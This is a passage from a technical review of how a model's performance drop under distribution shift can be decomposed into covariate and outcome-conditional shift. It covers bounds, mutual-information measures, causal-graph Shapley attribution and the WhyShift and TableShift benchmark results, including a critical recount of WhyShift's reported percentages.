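Δ_Y can be positive even when the relationship between covariates and outcome is the same in both populations. Suppose employment falls with age in the same way everywhere, from 60% at age 60 to 30% at age 70. If everyone in the source is 60 and everyone in the target is 70, the only possible pairing gives Δ_Y = 0.3. To interpret Δ_Y as a change in the relationship, an analyst must assume that outcomes vary little over the distance between paired cases. If an unchanged relationship varies by at most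 L per unit of distance, its contribution to Δ_Y can be as large as L times the average distance between paired cases. When populations barely overlap, the analyst needs this assumption most because comparable cases are missing, but it is also least plausible because the paired cases are far apart. The pairing also depends on how the analyst measures distance, for instance on how many years of age count as much as one year of education.

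Chen and Xia use the two measures to bound a model's loss in the target:

target loss ≤ source loss + K_h K_2 Δ_X + K_1 Δ_Y.

Here K_h is the most that the prediction can change per unit of distance between covariates. K_1 is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the outcome, and K_2 is the most it can change per unit change in the prediction. The proof pairs each source case with a target case and bounds how much their losses can differ. It requires a smooth model and a smooth loss, but not a smooth relationship between X and Y. The need for a smooth model rules out random forests and boosted trees, whose predictions jump at each split. The bound also doesn't divide up the actual drop, because its terms can't be negative and may add up to far more than the drop.

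In their main test on tabular data, Chen and Xia predicted the heat stability of mutated enzymes from 20 features, using about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a small neural network on the 60 families with the lowest error in an initial training run and treated each of the other 120 as a target. The estimated bound was generally just above the actual error, and they concluded that large outcome-conditional shift had caused the poor predictions. They also applied the bound to features learned by neural networks on two image datasets. The bound tracked the error well on colored handwritten digits. It was looser on photographs and drawings of objects but still followed the trend in the error.

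The conclusion about enzymes is less certain than the bound, because the estimate of Δ_Y includes noise as well as change. The estimator averages the differences between paired individuals' outcomes instead of comparing the outcome distributions. If half the people in each population have jobs, and the covariates are unrelated to employment, then paired people will differ half the time, and the estimate will be about 0.5 even though Δ_Y is zero. Chen and Xia prove that the overestimate is at most the sum of the two populations' irreducible errors, measured as standard deviations. In simulations with a true Δ_Y of 1, the estimate was too high by 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 1.45 when it was 2. Estimates for noisy outcomes such as employment could therefore be large even if the relationship between covariates and outcome is the same in every population.

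### Measuring change only within the overlap

Oda's measure D, the difference in log loss between a domain classifier that uses only X and one that also uses Y, needs no assumption about distance because it ignores the cases without a counterpart. Oda calls it the conditional Jensen–Shannon discrepancy (CJSD). It comes from an identity about mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If T records which population a case comes from, then

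I(T; X, Y) = I(T; X) + I(T; Y | X).

The left side is the information that the covariates and outcome together give about which population a case came from. On the right, I(T; X) is the information from the covariates alone, and D = I(T; Y | X) is what the outcome adds. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, had already used this identity to separate covariate shift from concept shift. They also linked it to prediction. When the two populations are equally large, the amounts by which any model's log loss exceeds the lowest possible loss in each population add up to at least 2D. So if D is positive, no single model that uses only X can achieve the lowest possible loss in both.

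Let a and b be the source's and the target's outcome distributions at x, and w the probability that a case with covariates x comes from the source. The contribution of such cases to D is

H(wa + (1 − w)b) − wH(a) − (1 − w)H(b),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If only one population contains x, then w is 0 or 1 and the expression is zero for any a and b. In the example with people over 65, D would be the same whether the source's missing error rate was 10% or 40%.

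D is therefore zero for every pure covariate shift, even one that leaves no overlap. Oda compared it with a score based on training a model in each population and testing it in the other. As Oda moved two populations apart without changing the relationship, that score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 because the models had to extrapolate, while D stayed within 0.002 of zero. This result is partly automatic, because D would also approach zero if the relationship had changed only outside the overlap.

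D can't exceed the log loss of the best classifier that uses only X, because log loss can't fall below zero. That loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the covariates give no information about which population a case came from, and close to zero when they identify it almost perfectly. Oda recommends postponing a decision when the covariates separate the populations well and D is small.

Oda also tested D on real records. In forest cover data, Oda swapped the labels of two easily confused classes in a region containing 22% of cases. The covariates were unchanged, so monitors of the inputs could not detect the swap, but D was nine standard errors above zero. INSECTS, a dataset with documented changes over time, is a more natural test. D was between 0.13 and 0.24 for these changes, with a ceiling of about 0.4. When the same temperature conditions returned, D was 0.03 or less, as it should be if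 the old relationship had returned too. In an image dataset labeled by many people, D detected random errors that Oda had added to 10% of the labels, but differences between real groups of annotators were too small to detect.

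## Splitting the change by label, by causal graph or by variable

The decompositions described so far all divide the data into X and then Y given X. Probability theory allows the opposite just as well:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y).

An analyst can therefore attribute part of a performance drop to a change in how common each outcome is, and the rest to a change in what cases with each outcome look like. Choosing this split determines which two distributions the analyst replaces, and the order of replacement is a separate choice.

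### Starting from the label

Suppose an email filter uses one feature, whether a message contains a link. Links appear in 80% of spam and 20% of ordinary mail, and neither figure changes. The only change is that spam falls from 50% to 20% of all mail:

| Quantity | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, as a share of all mail | 50% | 20% |
| Share of spam with a link | 80% | 80% |
| Share of ordinary mail with a link | 20% | 20% |
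| Share of all mail with a link | 50% | 32% |
| Chance that a message with a link is spam | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that a message without a link is spam | 20% | 6% |

The usual split uses the last three rows, so it shows both covariate shift and outcome-conditional shift, as it would for the pneumonia outbreak described earlier.

The two ways of splitting can give very different accounts of a model's losses. Suppose the filter deletes every message with a link, and its users count a deleted ordinary message as a loss of 4 and a delivered spam message as a loss of 1. Total loss per 100 messages then rises from 50 to 68. Starting from the label, the change in average loss is

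Σ (q(y) − p(y)) × L_P(y) + Σ q(y) × (L_Q(y) − L_P(y)),

where p(y) and q(y) are the shares of each label in the source and the target, and L_P(y) and L_Q(y) are the average losses among cases with that label. The average loss is 0.2 per spam message and 0.8 per ordinary message in both populations. The second sum is therefore zero, and the change in the amount of spam accounts for all 18 points. Replacing the covariates first instead gives a covariate term of −10.8 and an outcome term of 28.8. An analyst who saw only those figures might start looking for a missing feature, when all that happened was that spammers sent less mail.

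The label-first split has the reverse problem. If only the distribution of X changes and the distribution of Y given X stays fixed, both of the split's parts, the distribution of Y and the distribution of X given Y, will generally change.

The more natural split depends on what can change by itself. Spammers can send less mail without writing it differently, and a disease can spread without changing its symptoms. Models for these tasks predict causes from effects, so it is natural to start with the label. When a model predicts effects from causes, it is more natural to start with the covariates. Zhang and colleagues put tumor detection in tissue images in this second group, because pathologists produce the labels by looking at the images. But tumors also affect how tissue looks, so the causal direction depends on whether Y means the pathologist's verdict or the tumor itself.

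Processes with opposite causal directions can produce the same drop in performance, so the size of the drop doesn't identify the direction. Zhang and colleagues compare two such processes. In the first, the outcome has a normal distribution whose mean moves from μ₁ to μ₂, and the feature is the outcome plus noise. In the second, the feature has that distribution, and the outcome is the feature plus noise. For a model that predicts the outcome as φx, where x is the feature, the average squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both. The change should be attributed to the outcome's distribution in the first process and to the feature's distribution in the second.

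Labeled data from both populations can help show which split is right. In the email example, an analyst might find that the share of messages with links stayed the same within spam and within ordinary mail. If the true split were X and then Y given X, two separate changes would have had to cancel exactly to produce that pattern. The data don't help in this way when both parts have changed under either split.

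The choice matters even more when the target has no labels. Suppose an analyst knows only that the share of messages with links fell from 50% to 32%. If the link rates within spam and ordinary mail are fixed, then 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.32, so the share of spam, s, is 20%. If the chances of spam with and without a link are fixed, the share is 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 = 39%. The research field that studies how to estimate such shares is called quantification. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note that quantification methods have been tested mostly under label shift, which they call prior probability shift. They found that many methods that cope with label shift don't necessarily cope with other kinds.

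### Attribution along a causal graph

Many datasets fit neither split, because some features cause the outcome and others result from it. If the outcome is whether a person has a job, for example, education is a cause and income is an effect. A causal graph can represent both, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it.

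Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use such a graph to divide the data into one distribution per variable:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

They call each factor a causal mechanism and assume one mechanism can change without affecting the others. In the email example, spam is the parent of links, so the mechanisms are the share of email that is spam and the link rate within spam and within other email.

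They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the whole distribution has moved. This is the average, over the new data, of the logarithm of the ratio of each case's new probability to its old one. It is convenient because the divergence of the whole distribution equals the sum of the divergences of the mechanisms. In the email example it is 0.193. If the graph has an arrow from spam to links, all of this is attributed to the share of spam. With the arrow reversed, about a third is attributed to the share of messages with links and two thirds to the chance of spam given a link.

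The sum no longer works for explaining a change in one variable, such as average income. The order of replacement matters again, so Budhathoki and colleagues use the Shapley value. They tried this on 30,718 US census records from 1994, to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. Their graph had arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. The method attributed almost the whole difference to the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different jobs. Differences in education, and in income given education and occupation, contributed almost nothing. Like older wage-gap decompositions, this doesn't show why men and women had different jobs. The graph also used only two of the 14 other attributes in the data.

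The method would also count sampling noise as a contribution, because two samples from the same population will give slightly different estimates of every mechanism. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore suggest first testing whether each variable, given its parents, still depends on which sample a case came from. If it doesn't, the analyst can pool the samples and give that mechanism a contribution of zero.

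### From distributions to a model's losses

A mechanism can change a lot without affecting a particular model, so Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to the model's loss. For any set C of mechanisms, they define

Val(C) = loss with the mechanisms in C from the target and the rest from the source − source loss.

A mechanism's contribution is again its Shapley value. In the example with young and old people, using only two mechanisms, X and Y given X, this gives the same 10 and 9 points. Five mechanisms can be changed in 120 different orders, but the analyst has to estimate the loss for only 32 combinations of changed and unchanged mechanisms.

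Zhang and colleagues estimate these losses by reweighting source cases. The weight for a combination is the product of one weight for each replaced mechanism. For the mechanism of a variable V, the weight is

w = [Pr(target | V, parents) / Pr(source | V, parents)] × [Pr(source | parents) / Pr(target | parents)].

The probabilities come from two domain classifiers, one using V and its parents and the other using only the parents. The part in the first brackets is how common this combination of V and its parents is in the target relative to the source. The rest of the formula removes the part of that ratio due to the parents alone. In the email example with equal-sized samples, spam with a link is 0.4 times as common in the target as in the source, and so is spam in general. The weight for the link mechanism is therefore 0.4/0.4 = 1, as it should be, since that mechanism didn't change.

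Their main test on medical records used a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die. They trained it on four hospitals in the Midwest and applied it to four in the South, with only 250 patients from the South. They also removed some older patients from the Midwestern data so they would know one cause of the drop in performance. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

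Zhang and colleagues then added more older patients to the Midwestern data and trained a new model. Its performance in the South was 10.8% better, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the Southern patients alone, or on both regions merged, worked less well because there were few Southern patients. So the method helped identify a useful fix. The experiment is weaker evidence for the exact figure of 29.5%, and it provides little evidence that the method divided the other 70% correctly, since nobody knows the true division.

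### When the graph is wrong

All of this depends on having the right graph. Zhang and colleagues simulated a population in which only Y given X changed. With the correct graph, the method attributed none of the drop to X. With the arrow reversed, it divided the drop between the distribution of Y and the distribution of X given Y, just as the usual split found two changes in the email example when there was only one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this attribution may still be meaningful, though less succinct, but someone who used it to choose a repair could easily repair the wrong thing.

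Data alone usually can't show which graph is right. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that the data can't identify the contributions unless they identify the graph. The number of possible graphs also grows very fast with the number of variables, with up to 64 ways to place arrows among three variables and more than 10²⁷ among ten.

Two of the researchers behind the 2021 method later reported several practical problems with it in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026), which tried to explain changes in revenue on a large shopping site. Comparing one month with the next gave about 30 daily observations per period, and the results were too noisy to use. When they compared whole years for one vendor, the graph-based method disagreed with a simpler formula common in industry. The two gave opposite roles to page views and the conversion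 rate, and nothing in the data showed which was right.

They also argue that the Shapley value averages over impossible orders. If prices affect sales, they want the analyst to change prices first and sales second, but the Shapley value gives the reverse order equal weight. The objection is fair if prices did change first. But customers can become more sensitive to prices before any price changes, so an arrow from prices to sales doesn't by itself make the reverse order impossible.

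A medical-imaging study shows how these difficulties combine in practice. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied neural networks that mark multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. A network may do worse at a new hospital because the scanner produces different images (the acquisition mechanism) or because the experts there mark lesions differently (the annotation mechanism). The data covered 53 patients from four imaging centers, with markings by seven annotators. Gordaliza and colleagues measured performance by the Dice score, which is the overlap between the network's markings and the annotator's. The average contributions to the drop in this score, with their spread, were:

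| What changed | Annotation | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| The imaging center | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both experiments, the method attributed the larger average contribution to the mechanism that Gordaliza and colleagues had meant to change. That is encouraging, but every spread is larger than its average, so the method would be much less dependable for a single hospital. The researchers did not know the true contributions, so they could not check the estimates against them, and they recommend tests on synthetic data.

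The formula that Gordaliza and colleagues print for the weights uses only the classifier that takes a variable and its parents as input, and leaves out the correction for the parents. If their calculations follow this formula, new scanners would change the annotation weights even if annotators kept working in the same way, because the images are parents of the annotations. That might account for some of the 2.6% in the second row. Gordaliza and colleagues attribute the leftover contributions to changes that overlap in real data.

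### Attribution to variables without a full graph

Feng and colleagues wanted to know which variables matter without drawing a complete causal graph. They ask the analyst only to divide the covariates into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest, such as diagnoses. They then replace the distributions of the baseline variables, the other covariates given the baseline ones, and the outcome given all covariates, in that order. The contributions from the two groups of covariates add up to the usual covariate term. Finally, they divide the contributions of the other covariates and of the outcome among individual variables, which requires defining a shift confined to some of those variables.

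For covariates, the definition gives the chosen variables their target distribution and keeps the source distribution of the remaining covariates conditional on the chosen ones. This assumes that the chosen variables come causally before the others, so it replaces the full causal graph with a series of guesses about order.

Defining a shift in the outcome for one variable by letting the new risk depend only on that variable can create a change where there was none. Suppose the risk of hospital readmission depends on age and kidney disease, and hasn't changed. If an analyst defines a "kidney-disease shift" by letting the new risk depend only on kidney disease, old and young patients with the disease are assigned the same risk, even though their actual risks still differ.

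Feng and colleagues avoid this by keeping the old risk as an input. They define a shift confined to certain variables by giving each person the average risk in the target among people with the same old risk, baseline variables and values of the chosen variables. If the relationship hasn't changed, everyone keeps their old risk. Suppose a group of patients all had an old risk of 40%, but in the target the risk is 60% for those with kidney disease and 20% for an equal number without it. A shift confined to kidney disease reproduces both figures, while a shift confined to a diagnosis unrelated to kidney disease leaves everyone at 40%.

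They score each candidate by how well it reproduces the pattern of changes in loss across different kinds of people:

score = 1 − (average of (Δ_s − Δ)²) / (average of Δ²).

Here Δ is the full change in the conditional loss for one kind of person, and Δ_s is the change under the candidate shift. Suppose the target contains two equally large groups, whose error rates rose by 30 and 10 points:

| Shift | Change in group 1 | Change in group 2 | Average change | Score |
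|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shift | 30 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Candidate A | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Candidate B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Candidate C | 0 | 40 | 20 | −0.8 |

Candidate C gets the average exactly right but puts most of the errors in the wrong group. A method that used only average loss would rate it a perfect explanation. Feng and colleagues show this failure in a simulation where one variable affects another and only the upstream variable's distribution changes. Their score ranked the upstream variable higher, while three other methods favored the downstream one.

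Shapley values then divide the score among the variables. The results are shares of the variation in loss changes, not points of the performance drop. The baseline variables have no such breakdown, because the covariate score compares groups of people with the same baseline values.

### Confidence intervals for the scores

These scores are harder to estimate than the whole covariate or outcome term. Feng and colleagues again use debiased estimators, but the definition of an outcome shift compares people with exactly the same old risk, and the usual way of deriving a correction fails there because it requires a derivative that doesn't exist. They therefore round each risk to the nearest five percentage points. The estimator also averages over pairs of people, because it has to combine one person's values of the chosen variables with other people's values of the remaining ones.

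Sixteen diagnoses have 65,536 possible subsets, too many to score individually. Feng and colleagues score a random sample of subsets and widen the confidence intervals to allow for the ones they skipped. In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time once the samples were large, while intervals from uncorrected estimates did not. The theory behind the intervals assumes that the populations overlap well and that the rounded risks are almost always right.

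Feng and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether patients at a San Francisco hospital will be readmitted within 30 days. They trained the model on patients in general, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on patients with heart failure. Most of the drop was due to covariate shift. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did little to show which variables mattered. Two diagnoses stood out in the method's scores: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. Doctors at the hospital found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients report using drugs or other substances now or in the past. The confidence intervals were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

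In their other study, a model predicted whether people have public health insurance. Accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because of outcome-conditional shift, and income was clearly the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may differ between the states, but different eligibility rules for public insurance could produce the same result. The method identifies income, but an analyst would have to read the rules to find out which explanation is right.

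An analyst without outcome data can still study why a model's predictions changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The method attributes a change in the average prediction to changes in the share of cases with a yes at each question. In one example, the average predicted house price was $60,400 higher in high-income parts of California than in low-income parts. More than half of that difference came from the high-income areas having a larger share of houses with more than six rooms and, among those houses, a smaller share with more than one bedroom. This method can't detect outcome-conditional shift, because a fixed model's predictions depend only on X.

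### Credit for a change that didn't happen

Dividing the outcome term among variables can be arbitrary even in a simple linear model. In the earlier wage example, the unexplained $2 consisted of $1 from women's lower reward for experience and $1 from their lower starting wage. If the analyst instead records experience as years above or below ten, women's average experience becomes zero, because they average ten years, and the reward for experience contributes nothing. The whole $2 is then attributed to women's lower baseline wage, now measured at ten years' experience, even though nobody's pay has changed.

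Quintero and colleagues found a worse problem when they tried to extend the wage-gap method to flexible models. They needed to split a complicated prediction function into a separate piece for each variable, and there are several machine learning methods for doing this. A common one is functional ANOVA, which writes the function as the sum of a constant, a piece for each variable and pieces for their interactions. It centers each piece to average zero over the population.

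Their counterexample is a function that is the same in both populations, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. The two variables are independent and average 0 in population H. In population K, x₁ averages μ instead, and x₂ still averages 0. Functional ANOVA gives:

| Piece | Population H | Population K |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | μ |
| Piece for x₁ | x₁ | x₁ − μ |
| Piece for x₂ | x₂ | x₂ |

Quintero and colleagues measure the change in the relationship by swapping these pieces while keeping the covariates of population H. The average of the x₁ piece then goes from 0 to −μ. If μ is 5, an analyst would report that the outcome's dependence on x₁ had changed by −5, although the function is the same. The constant changes by +5, so the total outcome term is correctly zero. The error therefore appears only in the results for individual variables, which are what the method is meant to provide.

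The accumulated local effects method has the same flaw. It builds the piece for each variable from the function's slope in that variable, averaged over the population. For example, the slope of x₁ × x₂ with respect to x₁ is x₂. If the average of x₂ differs between the two populations, the piece for x₁ will differ even though the function hasn't changed.

For a sum of separate functions of independent variables, Quintero and colleagues proved that functional ANOVA avoids the error only if each function has the same average in both populations. Real populations seldom meet that condition, so the error isn't rare. Quintero and colleagues also proved that, for discrete covariates and under some smoothness conditions, a method always avoids the error only if its pieces don't depend on the covariate distribution. They conjecture that something similar holds for continuous covariates.

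One remedy is to center the pieces on a single fixed distribution for both populations, such as a uniform one. But a uniform distribution gives weight to combinations of covariates that neither population contains, and a flexible model's predictions there may be nonsense. Functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects use the actual covariate distribution for this reason. Feng and colleagues' method doesn't make the error this remedy is meant to fix, because when the relationship is unchanged, a shift confined to any set of variables leaves every risk as it was. But when the relationship has barely changed, the denominator of the score is close to zero, and small estimation errors can produce large scores.

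## How often outcome-conditional shift dominates in tabular data

The methods described so far explain one performance drop at a time. Knowing which term is usually larger would also help, because teams often have to prepare for a new population before they have any outcomes from it. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the first large attempt to count how often each term is larger. They concluded that outcome-conditional shift causes most of the large drops in tabular data (data arranged in rows of cases and columns of features). Most earlier benchmarks for distribution shift consisted of images or text, and Liu and colleagues argue that these benchmarks mainly contain covariate shift.

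### The WhyShift benchmark

The WhyShift benchmark uses five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Models predict whether a worker earns more than $50,000, whether a person aged 18 to 35 lives at the same address as a year earlier, and whether a low-income person under 65 has public health insurance. The other two are traffic datasets, used to predict whether a road accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes.

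The benchmark has 22 settings, each with one source and one or more targets. In one setting, for example, the source is California and the targets are the 50 other states in the data, counting Puerto Rico as a state. For every pair of source and target, Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, on the source and used DISDE to decompose its drop in accuracy on the target. They then calculated how much of the drop was in the outcome term:

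outcome share = E_S[R_Q − R_P] / (E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P]),

where S is DISDE's shared population. If the outcome share is above 50%, outcome-conditional shift accounts for most of the drop.

They illustrate the results with seven pairs, chosen to cover a wide range of outcome-conditional shift:

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Outcome share | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
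| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column comes from a separate test with many models. It shows how well a straight line predicts a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, where 1 is a perfect fit.

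Liu and colleagues constructed the shift in the last row by drawing two samples from California, one of mostly young people and the other of mostly older people. The relationship between the features and income should therefore be the same in both, and DISDE correctly attributed none of the 11.2-point drop to the outcome term. The drop also shows that a large enough covariate shift can seriously reduce performance.

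The move from California to Puerto Rico is very different. The two populations have a similar mix of sex and race. White men, for example, make up 33% of the Californian sample and 35% of the Puerto Rican one. But 41% of the Californians earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans. The model trained on California classified roughly 71% of Puerto Ricans correctly, while guessing "below $50,000" every time would have been correct for about 89%.

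### What the percentages count

Liu and colleagues report that 87.2% of pairs with a drop of more than 8 points had an outcome share above 50%, and 70.2% had one above 60%. In their introduction, they give a lower figure, writing that outcome-conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of pairs.

The number of pairs behind these percentages is unclear. The main text gives 169 as the number of pairs with drops of more than 8 points, but the appendix gives it as the total number of pairs in the selected settings, including those with small drops. The appendix is probably right, because no whole number of pairs out of 169 gives either 87.2% or 70.2%. Both percentages would fit 47 pairs (41 and 33) or 94 pairs (82 and 66), so the number of large drops was probably well below 169.

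The appendix also gives counts for all 22 settings, using a lower threshold of 5 points. Added up by task, they are:

| Task | Features | Pairs with a drop over 5 points | Outcome share above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, between states | 9 | 69 | 67 (97%) |
| Health insurance, between states | 18 | 115 | 104 (90%) |
| Same address, between states | 21 | 99 | 84 (85%) |
| Taxi ride, between cities | 7 | 5 | 4 |
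| Accident, between states | 47 | 56 | 21 (38%) |
| Health insurance, between years | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Income, constructed age shifts | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| All | | 350 | 280 (80%) |

The total is exactly 80%, which may be where the figure in the introduction comes from. But at least one of the counts must be wrong, because the appendix lists 31 large drops for accident models trained on California, a setting with only 13 targets. Without that setting, the total rises to 271 of 319 pairs, or 85%, and the figure for accidents rises to 12 of 25.

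Outcome-conditional shift was the main cause of roughly 80% to 87% of the large drops, depending on the count used. The share is this high mostly because 283 of the 350 pairs are comparisons between states in the census data. Outcome-conditional shift did not dominate in the accident data.

### Why the selection of pairs matters

A minimum drop is necessary because the outcome share is the outcome term divided by the total drop. If the covariate term is 6 points and the outcome term is −5, the total drop is 1 point and the outcome share is −500%, which is useless as a description. But requiring a minimum drop also excludes every pair in which the relationship changed and the model did as well or better.

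The twelve settings that compare states in the census data contain 600 pairs. Accuracy fell by more than 5 points in 283 of them, and outcome-conditional shift was the main cause in 255 of those, or 90%. An analyst who sees a drop that large after moving a model between states therefore has good reason to suspect outcome-conditional shift. The 90% figure doesn't apply to someone who is only planning to move a model, because in more than half of the 600 pairs accuracy fell by 5 points or less, or didn't fall at all.

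Selecting pairs by the size of the drop also favors whichever cause varies more from pair to pair. Suppose the covariate term is always between 0 and 3 points, while the outcome term ranges from −10 to 10. If only pairs with drops of more than 8 points are selected, each will have an outcome term of more than 5 points, so outcome-conditional shift will dominate in all of them. The outcome term may still be close to zero in many of the other pairs.

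The 50 pairs in a census setting aren't independent observations, because they all use the same source sample and an unusual source affects every one of them. Among models that predict whether people stayed at the same address, outcome-conditional shift was the main cause of all 17 large drops when the source was Pennsylvania, but only 9 of 17 when it was California.

### How the method affects the count

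A cutoff of 50% treats an outcome share of 51% the same as one of 100%. About 17% of the large drops had an outcome share between 50% and 60%, so small errors could change how they are classified. In the census tests that Cai and colleagues used to check DISDE, the standard error of the outcome term was up to 1 point. An error of that size would shift the outcome share of an 8-point drop by 12.5 percentage points.

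DISDE can also be biased, since a weak domain classifier inflates the outcome term and poor overlap can shrink it. Liu and colleagues used XGBoost as the domain classifier, which is a strong choice for tabular data but can still miss differences between domains when the sample is small.

These errors may be part of the reason the tasks differ so much. In the four comparisons between US states, the percentage of large drops dominated by outcome-conditional shift falls steadily as the number of features rises, from 97% with 9 features to 38% with 47. We would expect a smaller outcome term with more features, because they leave out less of what determines the outcome. But more features also tend to reduce overlap, which can move more of the drop into the covariate terms. The four tasks differ in many other ways too, so we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. A better test would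 be to remove features from the accident data one group at a time and repeat the decomposition each time.

The counts also apply only to XGBoost. A logistic regression trained on the same state makes different errors and could have a different outcome share on the same target.

### More pairs, and the comparison with images

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues revised the study to cover 8 datasets, 172 pairs of populations, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations of those methods. They again found that outcome-conditional shift was the most common kind. They had added many more ways of training a model, but only a few more pairs.

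Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) covered far more pairs in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. For each of the three census tasks, they used each of 51 states as a source and the other 50 as targets, which makes 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in all. They also used DISDE with XGBoost, and concluded that outcome-conditional shift is more prevalent than covariate shift in tabular data.

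Using every state as a source removes the choice of sources, which was one weakness of the earlier count. But the 7,650 pairs still come from the same 51 places, the same survey and the same three questions, so they are strong evidence about American census data and add little about anything else. The accompanying charts are also easy to misread. For each task, Zeng and colleagues plot only the 500 pairs with the largest outcome terms, and outcome-conditional shift will tend to look dominant in any set of pairs chosen that way.

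Zeng and colleagues contrast these results with image data, where they say covariate shift is more dominant. The usual explanation is that people label a photograph by looking at it, so the photograph contains nearly everything that determines the label, and people in different places mostly agree about what a cat looks like, while a census record with nine features leaves out much of what determines someone's income. Liu and colleagues offer the same explanation for their own results as a conjecture, and expect the contrast to weaken when labels are very noisy.

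Decompositions of image models partly support this. For the satellite images that Cai and colleagues studied, the outcome term was zero under ordinary training but large under DANN, so the result for images depends on which features the network extracts. In Gordaliza and colleagues' brain scans, a change of annotator did alter the relationship between image and label.

Text may also omit more of the information needed to predict the outcome than the contrast with tabular data suggests. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide the shifts that affect language models into observable and unobservable parts. They argue that existing methods address only the observable part, and that the omitted variables can distort both training and evaluation. For example, whether a short product review is sarcastic may depend on who wrote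 it, which the text doesn't reveal.

### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

Earlier research on images found a pattern called "accuracy on the line". When researchers plotted many models' accuracy on the source against their accuracy on the target, the points lay close to a straight line. The model that did best on the source therefore usually did best on the target too, even though every model was less accurate on the target.

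Liu and colleagues tested this with 22 training methods, each in up to 200 configurations. The pattern held fairly well for the two pairs in which covariate shift dominated, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.84. For the other five pairs, R² was between 0.04 and 0.51. The ranking of methods also changed between pairs.

Suppose one income model beats another by 3 points in California because it has learned that managers there usually earn more than $50,000. If only the mix of occupations changes in the target, this pattern still holds and will usually still help. If most managers in the target earn less than $50,000, the pattern causes errors, and the model that did better in California may do worse in the target.

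However, the outcome share doesn't precisely predict how badly the pattern will fail. The taxi pair had an outcome share of 100% and an R² of 0.51, while the accident pair had a share of 60% and an R² of 0.04. R² also depends on which models the analyst includes. A few very poor models can produce a convincing line because they do badly everywhere, while a set of equally good models may show no line.

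It is worth collecting some outcomes from the target before choosing a model. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a configuration for Puerto Rico. Three rules that used only Californian data gave similar results, including one that chose the model with the highest accuracy on the group it predicted least accurately. Choosing by accuracy on a sample of Puerto Ricans substantially improved the results for tree-based models and for some methods designed to be robust.

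### Why robust training gave no consistent advantage

Many of those robust methods are forms of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the source. DRO instead prepares for the worst population in a set U of populations close to the source:

choose the model f that minimizes the largest value of E_Q[loss of f] over all Q in U.

The analyst decides what counts as close, which determines how large U is. If U contains the real target, the model's average loss there can't exceed the worst case it was trained for.

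In WhyShift, these methods did well on some pairs and poorly on others, and their results were sensitive to the configuration. Methods that give extra weight to rare groups or outcomes did about as well as XGBoost, the model they were built on, and so did methods that try to treat groups of people more equally. Tree-based models were competitive in six of the seven pairs, but their accuracy fell about as much as other models' did. They did better in the target mainly because they started with higher accuracy in the source. In the 2025 revision, which covers about twice as many methods, robust methods were also no better than ordinary ones.

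Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reached a similar result on different data in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, and none consistently beat ordinary baselines such as boosted trees. Some robust methods reduced the accuracy gap between source and target but also lowered accuracy on the source. The gap can shrink this way without the model becoming more useful on the target. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 75% to 70% has a smaller gap than one whose accuracy falls from 82% to 72%, but it makes more errors on both source and target.

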